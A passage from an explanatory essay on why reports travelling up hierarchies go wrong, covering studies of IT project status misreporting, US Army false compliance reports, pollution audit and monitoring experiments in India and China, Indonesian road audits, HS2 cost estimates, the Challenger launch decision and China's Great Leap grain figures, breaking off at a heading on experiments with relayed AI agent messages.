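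The finding about power complicates the standard advice to put a senior executive in charge of every major project. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* accepts that such a sponsor helps secure money and attention, but warns that staff become less candid as the sponsor's power grows. One interviewee said that telling an executive vice president to cancel a favourite project would be "career suicide". The review recommends that project managers also report to a separate office whose head acts as their mentor. This would give the organisation a second channel, as Downs wanted, but the review presents no test of how well it works.

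In a survey of about 250 members of state government project teams, also covered by the review, people with higher career aspirations were again more likely to misreport, as were those more willing to take risks. Misreporting was also more likely in workplaces that tolerated self-interested behaviour than in those where staff kept strictly to rules or professional codes. A comparison of 162 professionals in the United States with 192 in Singapore found that the Americans' reporting depended more on the climate at work and responded more to promised rewards for accuracy. All the participants were taking evening master's classes, so they may not be typical of either country.

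Controls can apparently either reduce misreporting or provoke it. In *Biased project status reports*, Anandasivam and Premm (2009) surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on computer systems for government agencies, and found more bias in projects that were large, important or lacking in controls. Yet in the state projects that Keil and colleagues studied, heavier auditing sometimes made staff more guarded. Both findings could hold if "controls" mostly means clear plans and milestones, which make a false report harder to write, and if staff in the state projects became guarded because they considered the scrutiny unfair. The surveys do not separate the effects of planning from those of scrutiny.

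The 14 studies in the review broadly agree, but this is weaker support than 14 independent studies would provide, because at least one of the review's four authors took part in each. Some were role-play experiments or questions about imaginary projects. As Carrier Management points out, all 14 concerned information technology, and a factory manager reporting on output, or a nurse reporting on a ward, may behave differently.

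### Warnings that executives ignore

Decision-makers sometimes receive bad news and do not act on it. In case studies covered by *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, including three failed Canadian computer projects, staff had told powerful decision-makers about serious problems before the projects collapsed. An employee on one of the Canadian projects said the pressure to continue was high because the project was so prominent. Many auditors, whose job is to give such warnings, similarly said that executives played down or ignored their findings.

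The messenger's standing seems to matter. When the researchers gave 60 students a negative report and information about its author, the author's credibility strongly influenced whether students thought the message was relevant. A follow-up study found that people are more likely to ignore a warning if it comes from someone whose official role doesn't include giving warnings, as an auditor's or risk manager's does. This is a problem for a delegation chain, because the worker who knows most about the old records has the least official standing.

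These accounts probably make executives look worse than they are. They come largely from the people who gave the warnings, and the case studies are of projects that failed. An executive who rejected a mistaken warning and delivered a good system would not appear in them. Subordinates also find it hard to tell whether an executive has ignored a warning or weighed it and decided to continue. In Levitt and Snyder's model, a principal should sometimes promise to continue a weak project so that people will be honest about it.

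But if executives ignore warnings, subordinates have little reason to keep sending them, and their reports may become uninformative, like the babbling in the cheap talk model.

### Requirements that nobody could meet

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes reports that could be satisfactory only if they were false. In 2002, a US Army War College study found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training from company commanders, who had only 256 days available. Even a perfectly efficient company could have completed only 86% of it. Ten years later, Army inspectors visited 16 locations to see how companies were coping with the training and paperwork required in the deployment cycle, and found none where companies could complete everything.

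Commanders rarely had the option of reporting that they had not complied with a requirement. Wong and Gerras asked scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, what they did instead. Some squads chose their cleverest member to take an online course nine times, once in each soldier's name. One unit counted its quarterly training on preventing sexual assault as done after radioing a three-word instruction to its platoons. A captain reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, while believing that they would all break down if moved.

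Some false reports came from the length of the chain itself. One brigade commander had to submit a weekly report on Friday, so the battalions reported on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday. The companies therefore had to describe events that had not happened yet.

The recipients generally knew the reports were unreliable. Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust the compliance data, and one admitted sending in false figures in an earlier post. This resembles babbling more than successful deception, since the reports misled few people but also gave them little information. The false reports still did harm, because a staff officer who discounts every report of 100% cannot tell which units are actually trained. And if every company reports full compliance, headquarters has no figures with which to argue that the list of requirements is too long.

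Officers defended themselves by saying that they lied only about trivial matters. One said that reports with an obvious purpose, such as a request to evacuate casualties, were prompt and accurate. But each officer had to decide alone what counted as trivial, and they disagreed. Some saw no need to report that a soldier had fired a weapon by accident, while others thought it a serious breach of discipline. The false reports also extended beyond training and paperwork. One captain falsified a report of how close a lieutenant had been to a bomb, because an accurate report might have led to the lieutenant's evacuation and left the soldiers without a leader. A colonel said that assessments of partner forces started low when an American unit arrived and improved by the time the unit was ready to leave.

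Wong and Gerras think that impersonal forms make lying easier, since an officer who would not lie to a superior's face may be comfortable falsely ticking a box. They did not test this, and in Sussman and Sproull's experiment people distorted bad news less when they delivered it by email. Both could be right if distance makes it easier for people to say what they already want to say.

The interviews cannot show how common false reports are, because Wong and Gerras do not present their officers as a random sample and give no rate of misreporting. But the interviews are unusually good evidence of the limits of questionnaires. Officers typically began by denying that they had ever sent a false report, and usually took about 20 minutes to hint otherwise. A short survey would have recorded only the denials, so if project managers are similar, the figure of 60% could well be too low.

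Stricter enforcement would not have solved the Army's problem. The earlier calculation of how many checks deter a lie assumed that a worker could admit to an untested batch without penalty. But a company commander who truthfully reported 85% would have stood out among colleagues who all claimed 100%, at a time when the Army was cutting jobs. More inspections would have caught many commanders but would not have given them the missing 41 days. Wong and Gerras recommend that senior leaders shorten the list and sometimes accept 85%. They also want the Army to stop using officers' signatures to verify minor matters that it could sample or audit. For example, officers had to attest in their evaluations that they had begun a review of their leadership by colleagues within the past three years, which a computer could easily have checked.

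## Field studies that compared reports with independent measurements

Researchers can measure the work themselves, at about the same time and place as the person reporting on it, so that they don't have to rely on people to admit to false reports. They can then compare the two figures to find how often the reports are wrong, by how much and in which direction.

The independent measurement can also be wrong. Random errors make any single comparison unreliable but tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. An instrument that always reads too high is a bigger problem because it makes honest reports look false. A randomised experiment reduces this problem because the same instrument measures both groups, so a constant error drops out when researchers compare them. The pattern of gaps between reports and measurements often helps distinguish lies from mistakes, though the size of a gap does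 not. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth and should not cluster just below a legal limit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

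Under strict formal rules, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But many auditors were probably not doing the work, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment, cost roughly 40,000. A plant in Gujarat could reward a lenient auditor by hiring the same firm again, although Tirole expected outside auditors to have little time to exchange favours with the people they assess.

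The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this type of audit. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work and a small profit.
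- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the colleges would choose.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

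The colleges were not eligible to audit these plants, so they could not win business by being lenient. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The auditors did not know about these checks in advance, and the results did not affect their pay or go to the regulator.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that dust in chimney gases was within the legal limit at 93% of plants, and they placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit, but also more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it easier to report a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. The regulator could therefore learn little from a report of narrow compliance about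 whether a plant was dirty or clean.

The pattern was similar for the other pollutants. The estimates for all the pollutants together imply the following:

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform thus reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors in the reformed system still reported dust readings in the narrow band below the limit for 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

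The reform evidently changed auditors' reports by changing their incentives, not just by attracting more honest auditors. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the reformed rules.

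Back-checks gave no information about the roughly 30% of plants that filed no audit in a typical year. Filing rates were similar in the two systems, but there were signs that especially dirty plants in the ordinary system had not filed. Adjusting for differences between plants that filed and those that did not reduces the estimated fall in false compliance from 23 percentage points to 19.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had not filed. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

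The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit could expect a letter, so accurate reports gave the worst polluters much more to fear.

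### Which part of the reform deserves the credit

Every plant in the reformed system received all the reforms together, so the experiment could measure only their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who received a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Back-checks would achieve less if plants could still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

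The evidence about the accuracy bonus is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Reports in the ordinary system showed no such rise. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus made reports more accurate. But they did not assign the bonus at random, and other things changed at about the same time. For example, they applied the pay formula to each auditor's first-year readings to show how it worked, so the auditors also learned how accurate they had been.

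The evidence that back-checks have an independent effect is similarly tentative. Audit firms reported more accurately at plants in the ordinary system if the colleges had recently back-checked one of the firms' clients, presumably because the firms realised that it could happen again. The 20% rate happens to match the worked example of the deterrence formula, but the result does not show that 20% is the right rate in general, because nobody measured what auditors gained from a false report.

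The reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, according to a rough calculation that Duflo and colleagues call far from definitive. They also warn that the effects could weaken after two years if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Road projects in Indonesia

A government could monitor public works by paying inspectors or by asking the people who use the works to monitor them. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested both approaches in a randomised experiment on village road projects in Indonesia. The experiment covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials.

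Each village reported what it had spent on its road. Olken had engineers independently estimate the quantity and price of everything that went into the road, then subtracted their estimate of the total cost from the reported amount to calculate missing expenditure. Engineers can misjudge how much gravel lies under a road, but their errors should be about the same in villages with and without an audit.

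Ordinarily, a project had a 4% chance of a government audit. Announcing that an audit was certain reduced missing expenditure by about eight percentage points, which more than paid for the audits. Encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of the spending.

Olken suggests that the villagers' monitoring suffered from free-riding, in which each person leaves a shared task to others. A worker who is not paid for a day's work has a strong personal reason to complain, but missing gravel harms each villager only a little, so nobody has much reason to measure it. Similarly, drivers would complain if their own records vanished from the licence database, but few would ask whether the ministry had tested its backups.

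This result may understate what villagers can do by themselves. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a reanalysis also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, found that participation greatly reduced missing expenditure in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor a project when they know a credible auditor is coming. The audits might also have prevented the same losses before villagers could. Either way, local oversight seems more useful as a substitute for audits than as an addition to them. The finding comes from dividing up the data from an old experiment, so a new experiment needs to confirm it.

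### China's automated air monitors

A principal can also try to remove the human reporter. In China, city leaders' promotions depended partly on air quality, and their own local governments supplied the figures. After declaring a "war on pollution" in 2013, the central government introduced stations that measured the air and transmitted the readings automatically.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, estimated how far the earlier figures had been from the truth by comparing the pollution reported just before and just after the day a city automated its monitoring. They used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, because, unlike the researchers in Gujarat, they had no second reading of the same air. Actual pollution varies with the weather and the season, but there is no reason to expect it to jump on the day monitoring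 is automated. A jump in the reported figures therefore most likely means that the earlier reports were too low.

The study combines 654 of these comparisons, one for each monitoring station, in 123 cities. The reported concentration of PM10, particles less than ten micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the air had not changed, the old figures were about a quarter too low. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports that the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of the cities, which suggests that manipulation was widespread.

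The estimated rise varied a great deal between cities. It would probably have been fairly similar everywhere if the new equipment had simply read higher than the old.

Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results from the original data. The results held when they added weather stations and used different statistical adjustments. They also looked for a jump in satellite measurements of haze, which would suggest that the air had really become dirtier. They found none in the full sample. One version of the analysis showed a jump in part of the sample, but it was too small to matter.

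After automation, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%. Residents had apparently relied on the old figures, which made the air look safer than it was, and many had presumably gone without protection as a result.

### Tampering at the measuring stage

Automation made it harder to alter a reading after the instrument had taken it, but local environmental bureaus still operated the stations. Some bureaus sprayed water near the sensors to bring particles down. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

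In 2016, the central government transferred the operation of almost 1,500 stations to six private firms. It paid the firms itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces to make close ties with local officials less likely. A city could still hire the same firm for other work, such as running the city's own additional stations.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined 431 contracts between local environmental bureaus and the six firms. Before the reform, a city and a firm in their sample had a 12.5% chance of signing a contract in a given quarter. After it, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for firms that ran the city's national stations than for firms that did not. The increase occurred mainly in cities where the party secretary, the most powerful local official, was still young enough for promotion.

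After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its stations fell by 3.3% to 5%, while satellite estimates for the surrounding area showed no clear change. Local officials also shifted their air pollution penalties from factories within 15 kilometres of a station to more distant ones.

Rain usually lowers the readings by washing particles out of the air, but it lowered them less after a contract. This would be expected if somebody was already lowering the readings in dry weather by spraying water around the stations.

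The economist Lin Yang raises several objections in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (2026). A city might innocently hire a firm that already works there because it is easier to contact and perhaps cheaper. The local contracts were not very valuable, and a firm caught cheating would risk losing its contract with the central government. The satellite estimates are also averages over a wide area. If a city moved traffic or small factories a few kilometres from a station, the air at the station would really improve while the average stayed the same. And if officials had become more lenient towards large factories near the stations, the satellites should arguably have shown pollution rising there.

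Convenience may explain the contracts, but it doesn't explain why the stations' readings fell afterwards when the satellite estimates did not. Fisman and colleagues also compared these cities with others that signed contracts at the same time with one of the other five firms, and found an even larger effect on reported pollution. This makes it less likely that buying monitoring services lowers the readings in general. The comparison doesn't rule out that cities moved pollution away from the stations, which would game the measurement without falsifying it.

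Operators colluded in at least one city. In a 2018 case in Linfen that Yang describes, people blocked the sampling inlets, sprayed the sensors, aimed electric fans at them and restarted the equipment at night. This lowered the readings by 30% to 50%. The police detained 16 people, including environmental officials and employees of the firm that ran the stations. One prosecution is not enough to estimate how common such collusion is.

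Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the improvement in air quality in the affected cities, but this is the least certain figure in the study. It covers only cities that had high pollution to begin with. It also measures the loss against an estimate of what automation had achieved, although the reform being studied was the later transfer to private firms.

China's air did become much cleaner in these years. VoxChina's *China's War on Pollution* reports that average PM2.5, an even finer particle, fell by about 40% in the five years after 2013, and that satellites recorded similar declines. A distortion of 3% to 5% is also far smaller than the one automation removed. Yang argues that the transfer to private firms may still have helped, because a city that could once tamper with its own stations without paying anyone now had to pay for a contract.

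Someone who controls an instrument can distort its record by switching it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that local officials were suspected of shutting down during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. The monitor took 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had warned of bad air. Even if every reading it took was accurate, the average would be too low. Rechecking the recorded readings would not reveal this, so a checker would need to compare the dates of the missing readings with the pollution forecasts.

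### Reports on work that is hard to measure

All these studies examine reports about things that a second person can measure. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results, so a large and consistent difference between them needs explaining. Many status reports contain nothing that can be checked this way. If a director reports that the new database is well designed and a reviewer disagrees, both may be sincere.

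A back-checker can still measure parts of a project, such as the share of old licence records that open. But nobody can check a forecast that the system will be ready by spring until spring comes, and a missed date would not prove that the forecast was dishonest. A minister who checks only what can be counted may also encourage staff to concentrate on it, just as the Chinese cities may have cleaned the air only around the stations.

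A manager has less data than these researchers did, even when the reported quantity can be measured. A plant's emissions can change in the ten days between an audit and a back-check, so one mismatch is weak evidence of false reporting. Duflo and colleagues could detect false reporting because they had hundreds of pairs of readings. A minister who receives one report a month from each director would need years to collect that many.

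## Inquiries into large reporting failures

After a major failure, investigators can often obtain the documents that each layer of a hierarchy wrote and question the people who wrote them. The three cases here concern a British railway, an American space shuttle and China's grain harvests.

### HS2 and the department that oversaw it

High Speed Two (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham, which was originally meant to reach Manchester and Leeds. The Department for Transport funds and oversees the project, and a publicly funded company, HS2 Ltd, manages the contractors who build it. The UK government's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), known as the Lovegrove review, lists the published estimates for the London to Birmingham section, including the most that each allowed for contingencies:

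| Year of estimate | Cost in £ billion (2019 prices) |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 20.5 |
| 2013 | 26.8 |
| 2020 | 44.6 |
| 2023 | 54.0 |
| 2024 | 66.0 |
| 2026 | 82.2 |

HS2 Ltd attributes only 32% of its cost increase since 2020 to underestimation, according to *High Speed Two reset* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The company attributes the rest to inflation (34%), inefficient work (23%) and added scope (11%). The auditors did not check this breakdown.

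At the bottom of the chain, four joint ventures of construction firms do the main civil engineering. The government-commissioned *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (Stewart, 2025) found that the starting prices in their contracts had been lowered to what seemed affordable. In exchange, HS2 Ltd kept more of the risk, and its estimate of what that risk would cost proved very optimistic. Costs soon rose too high for the contractors to earn their bonus for saving money, and from then on they earned more as they spent more. The public knows least about this level of the chain because the published review omits its chapter on these contracts for commercial confidentiality.

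HS2 Ltd built its own estimate largely from its suppliers' figures and did too little to challenge them. Its internal reviewers mostly checked whether a figure had come through the proper process, and seldom whether it was right. The company was also slow to verify what contractors had already spent. The National Audit Office reports that by March 2025 the backlog of these checks averaged 21 months and covered nearly £5 billion of spending. HS2 Ltd and its contractors have since identified about £500 million of spending that fell outside the contracts or lacked records.

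HS2 Ltd's board received so much material that it struggled to find the bad news. One member described the data in 2019 as "a veil", and a review two years later found little improvement. People Lovegrove interviewed also said the board and senior managers had become "cheerleaders" for high-speed rail. On the Thames Tideway sewer project, by contrast, the board and executives spent three days going through the cost estimate before it went into the contracts.

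The department depended on the company for the vast bulk of its information, so it had the same problem as the board. Until the government approved main construction in 2020, neither the department nor the Treasury had a director on the board, although a senior official attended as an observer. The department had its own technical advisers inside the project, known as the project representative, but their core team was equivalent to only six full-time staff. The equivalent team on Crossrail, a London railway that Stewart says was no more than a fifth of the size, had five. The department and HS2 Ltd also left many of the advisers' recommendations unanswered.

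There were many checks, and one group of contracts went through eight levels of approval in eight months. But extra reviewers add little when they all work from the same figures, for the same reason that pooling reports fails in Liu and colleagues' model when everyone makes the same mistakes. Useful qualifications may also have been lost. An independent panel usually gave one of its two middle ratings, "reasonable" or "moderate", and sometimes added that HS2 Ltd should resolve certain problems before approval. Stewart could not establish whether the decision-makers had given these caveats enough weight. The panel carried out eight reviews of the main contracts before HS2 Ltd signed them and only one afterwards.

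### What ministers learned, and when

In January 2020, officials advised the prime minister, the chancellor and the transport secretary on whether to go ahead with HS2. They warned that costs might rise further, but wrote that the budget could absorb the increases seen on 70% to 75% of comparable projects. This implied that ministers needed to worry only if HS2 was among the worst quarter. Lovegrove considers this falsely reassuring, because the design was too immature and the project too unusual for such a comparison. The advice also relied heavily on a review led by a former chair of HS2 Ltd, and it did not set out options such as delaying construction to improve the design or the contracts.

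Ministers also had a channel that bypassed the hierarchy, but such a channel helps only if the principal can judge the information it provides. That same month Lord Berkeley, the review's vice-chair, published a dissenting report that doubted the costs, the schedule and the company's ability to manage the work. His estimates proved much closer to the current ones, but the rest of the panel had questioned his reasoning at length and rejected it. Lovegrove agrees that there was good reason to doubt Berkeley's method, and some later increases had causes that Berkeley did not identify.

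HS2 Ltd eventually told the department, in autumn 2022, that it could not meet its target cost, and a year later that it would probably exceed the whole budget. By then officials had stopped trusting its figures. In late 2023, HS2 Ltd estimated £49 billion to £57 billion, and the department preferred £45 billion to £54 billion. The department was partly allowing for the cancellation of the northern sections and for private money at Euston station, but Stewart thinks it also feared the company would spend a larger budget carelessly. The estimate of May 2026 is equivalent to £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion, so the department had lowered an estimate that was already far too low, much as the minister in the cheap talk example subtracts a month from every request.

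Neither review establishes that anyone at HS2 Ltd or in the department knowingly gave false figures, and Lovegrove found no reason to doubt the integrity of the civil servants. But both describe strong pressure towards optimism. Stewart found a desire to present an "affordable cost" at each major approval, and thinks the constant threat of cancellation discouraged people from sharing bad news. This kind of optimism is hard to separate from strategic misreporting, because people who want a project to survive may sincerely believe the lower figure. There may have been outright dishonesty further down the chain. In a statement to Parliament, *Resetting the High Speed Two (HS2) programme*, the transport secretary mentioned allegations that some suppliers had defrauded taxpayers and called for an investigation (Alexander, 2025).

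### Changes to reporting on HS2

The government has replaced HS2 Ltd's leaders and, as Alexander announced, reduced the company's freedom to commit money. Six new board members have experience of major projects, and the Treasury now sits with the department on a shareholder board. HS2 Ltd verifies contractors' costs every quarter. To produce the 2026 estimate, it divided the work into 21 projects, examined each one's scope, schedule, cost and risk, and had outside experts challenge the figures while the work was under way.

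By February 2026, the department and the company had carried out 45 of the 124 recommendations they had accepted from several reviews. The National Audit Office considers the approach reasonable but the new estimate still highly uncertain, and HS2 Ltd does not expect a firm baseline until spring 2027. A higher estimate is weak evidence of more candid reporting, because new managers can blame their predecessors for a high figure and benefit later if the project comes in below it. Prompt reporting of the next overrun that occurs under their own management would be stronger evidence.

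### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The weather was unusually cold, and cold rubber is slower to spring back into a gap.

A presidential commission led by William Rogers reconstructed the decision to launch Challenger. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, reported to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The manager of the whole shuttle programme and a senior official at headquarters ranked above them. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised Marshall by telephone not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. Marshall's managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it. During the break, a senior Thiokol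 manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation, although engineers still objected.

Marshall's managers did not tell the two levels above them about the dispute. The Rogers Commission concluded that the people at the top would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. The discussion of temperature concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, and those flights had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The link with temperature appears only when the undamaged flights are included. All four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damage, compared with three of about twenty in warmer weather. Officials at the top of the hierarchy also knew something about the problem. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol had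 briefed NASA headquarters on O-ring erosion while recommending that flights continue, and the commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to have required a repair before the next flight.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, added an appendix on the shuttle's reliability. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

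The flight record could not settle the disagreement, because even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of completing all 24 flights before the Challenger accident safely was still 79%. A manager who treated those successes as proof of safety made an honest but serious mistake, which Feynman compared to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was far closer than the managers'.

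Feynman suggested that the managers might have exaggerated their figure to secure funding, or might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argued for something closer to the second explanation. She began by suspecting that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but after studying years of internal documents she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. When O-rings first came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement, and slightly worse damage then looked acceptable too. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". People could sincerely report up the hierarchy that the damage was acceptable, even though their standard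 for acceptable damage had changed.

Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the evening before it. That evening, Thiokol's engineers said openly that the flight was outside their experience, and their managers overruled them after NASA, the customer, objected. Nobody had to lie for that to happen, but Thiokol had a commercial reason to please NASA. Vaughan answers the charge of concealment by arguing that Marshall's managers believed they had resolved the question at their own level, and that the rules did not require them to pass it on. If so, the reporting rules were as much at fault as the managers.

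### China's grain reports, 1958 to 1960

In 1958, China's leaders began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialise the country and collectivise its farms. Villages reported their harvests to Beijing through communes, counties and provinces. Officials at each level competed to promise and report more than their neighbours, and newspapers celebrated the record figures. That August, a commune in Hubei province claimed a rice yield of about 277 tonnes per hectare, roughly a hundred times an ordinary crop. Some local officials prepared for inspections by moving plants from several fields into one.

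The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes. It later reduced the figure to 250 million, and statistics published after the famine put it at 200 million. These later statistics also show how much grain the state took, some of which it sold back to villages:

| Year | Harvest (million tonnes) | Taken by the state (million tonnes) | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 48 | 25% |
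| 1958 | 200 | 59 | 29% |
| 1959 | 170 | 67 | 40% |
| 1960 | 144 | 51 | 36% |

The Chinese government originally announced a 1959 harvest of 270 million tonnes. The state took grain equal to 25% of that figure, the same share as in 1957. But the actual harvest was smaller than announced, and the grain left over was 30% less than in 1957. Estimates of deaths in the famine range from about 15 million to 45 million.

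The checks failed because the officials being checked controlled them or could punish the people who carried them out. Local party committees took charge of the statistical offices in 1958, so the people whose careers depended on the figures also supervised the statisticians. In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a letter to Mao Zedong. Mao dismissed Peng and attacked other doubters as "rightists", which showed every official below them the risk of reporting problems. When grain deliveries fell short, leaders often concluded that peasants were hiding food. Some peasants did hide food, which made the false harvest figures easier to believe.

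Chinese officials in 1958 had a reason to exaggerate, unlike Arrow's factory managers, who gain by understating their capacity. High figures brought the officials praise, while low ones suggested disloyalty. Mao had also made clear what answer he wanted, as leaders surrounded by yes men tend to do.

Economic historians have tried to measure the effect of career incentives. James Kai-sing Kung and Shuo Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. Provinces under alternate members took about three percentage points more of the harvest in excess procurement, and suffered more deaths. Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao (2014) disputed the data and the conclusion, and gave more weight to political loyalty. The comparison measures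 how much grain officials took, so it is only indirect evidence of why they falsified harvest figures.

False reports were only one cause of China's Great Famine. Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute about a third of the fall in grain output to moving workers and other resources out of farming, and more than a quarter to excessive procurement, which left farmers too hungry to work well. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that more people died in places that produced more food per person. They attribute this to a procurement system that set quotas in advance and could not adjust them when harvests fell short. Such a system could have caused many deaths even with honest harvest reports, because they would have arrived too late to change the quotas.

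### Relay loss, error and incentives in the three cases

Challenger is the clearest case of information being lost on its way up the hierarchy. A rule that the engineers' original recommendation go to the top along with the final one might well have stopped the launch. The same rule would have helped much less on HS2, where ministers could have read every contractor's figures and still received an estimate that was far too low. HS2 needed people with the time and skill to produce a competing estimate. In China, more expert statisticians would have been little use while officials could punish them for an accurate count.

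Strategic misreporting was most blatant in China, where officials staged evidence. It is harder to identify at NASA and HS2 because people there sincerely believed what they had an incentive to report. NASA's managers wanted to keep flying and thought the shuttle was safe, and HS2's supporters wanted the railway and thought it affordable. In both organisations, an honest mistake that favoured the programme met less resistance than one that threatened it. Marshall's managers demanded proof that the cold was dangerous, although the usual practice was to require proof that a launch was safe.

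There were warnings in every case, as in the surveys of executives who ignored bad news, but the people at the top had no way to tell which warnings deserved attention.

### Hindsight and selection

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) showed this by giving people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those told of a particular outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not told, even when asked to judge as if they did not know it. Lovegrove tries to correct for this effect in one instance. Officials had justified spending on HS2's first section partly by the benefits of the sections beyond Birmingham, and Lovegrove considers it unfair to blame them for not predicting that a later government would cancel those sections.

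Because inquiries study failures, they also cannot show how often the same faults are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 projects failed, and that managers ignored a warning on 80 of those 100 and on 540 of the 900 successful projects. Investigators who looked only at the failures would find an ignored warning in 80% of them and could overestimate how well it predicts failure. Only 13% of the projects with an ignored warning failed, compared with 5% of the rest. Ignoring warnings would still be a bad habit, but a manager who stopped work at every warning would halt 540 projects that would have succeeded, along with 80 that would have failed.

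The best protection is to examine cases that turned out differently. Vaughan reviewed the earlier launches and found that managers had accepted damaged O-rings many times without an accident. Kung and Chen compared provinces where the famine was severe with provinces where it was milder. Stewart compared HS2 with projects such as Thames Tideway, but that sewer was much smaller and simpler, and had private investors with their own money at stake. The comparison cannot show which of these differences produced the better reports.

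Repeated inquiries also cause problems. At least four other reviews of HS2 overlapped with Stewart's. They took up the time of the company's leaders and put them on the defensive, and Stewart warns that important messages get lost among so many recommendations.

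## Experiments on messages relayed between AI agents

Researchers can rerun a chain of AI agents with one layer removed, which they can't do with the officials who approved HS2. The agents in these experiments gained nothing from sending good news, so the results mostly concern information lost in relaying and honest errors.

### A news story passed along 100 times

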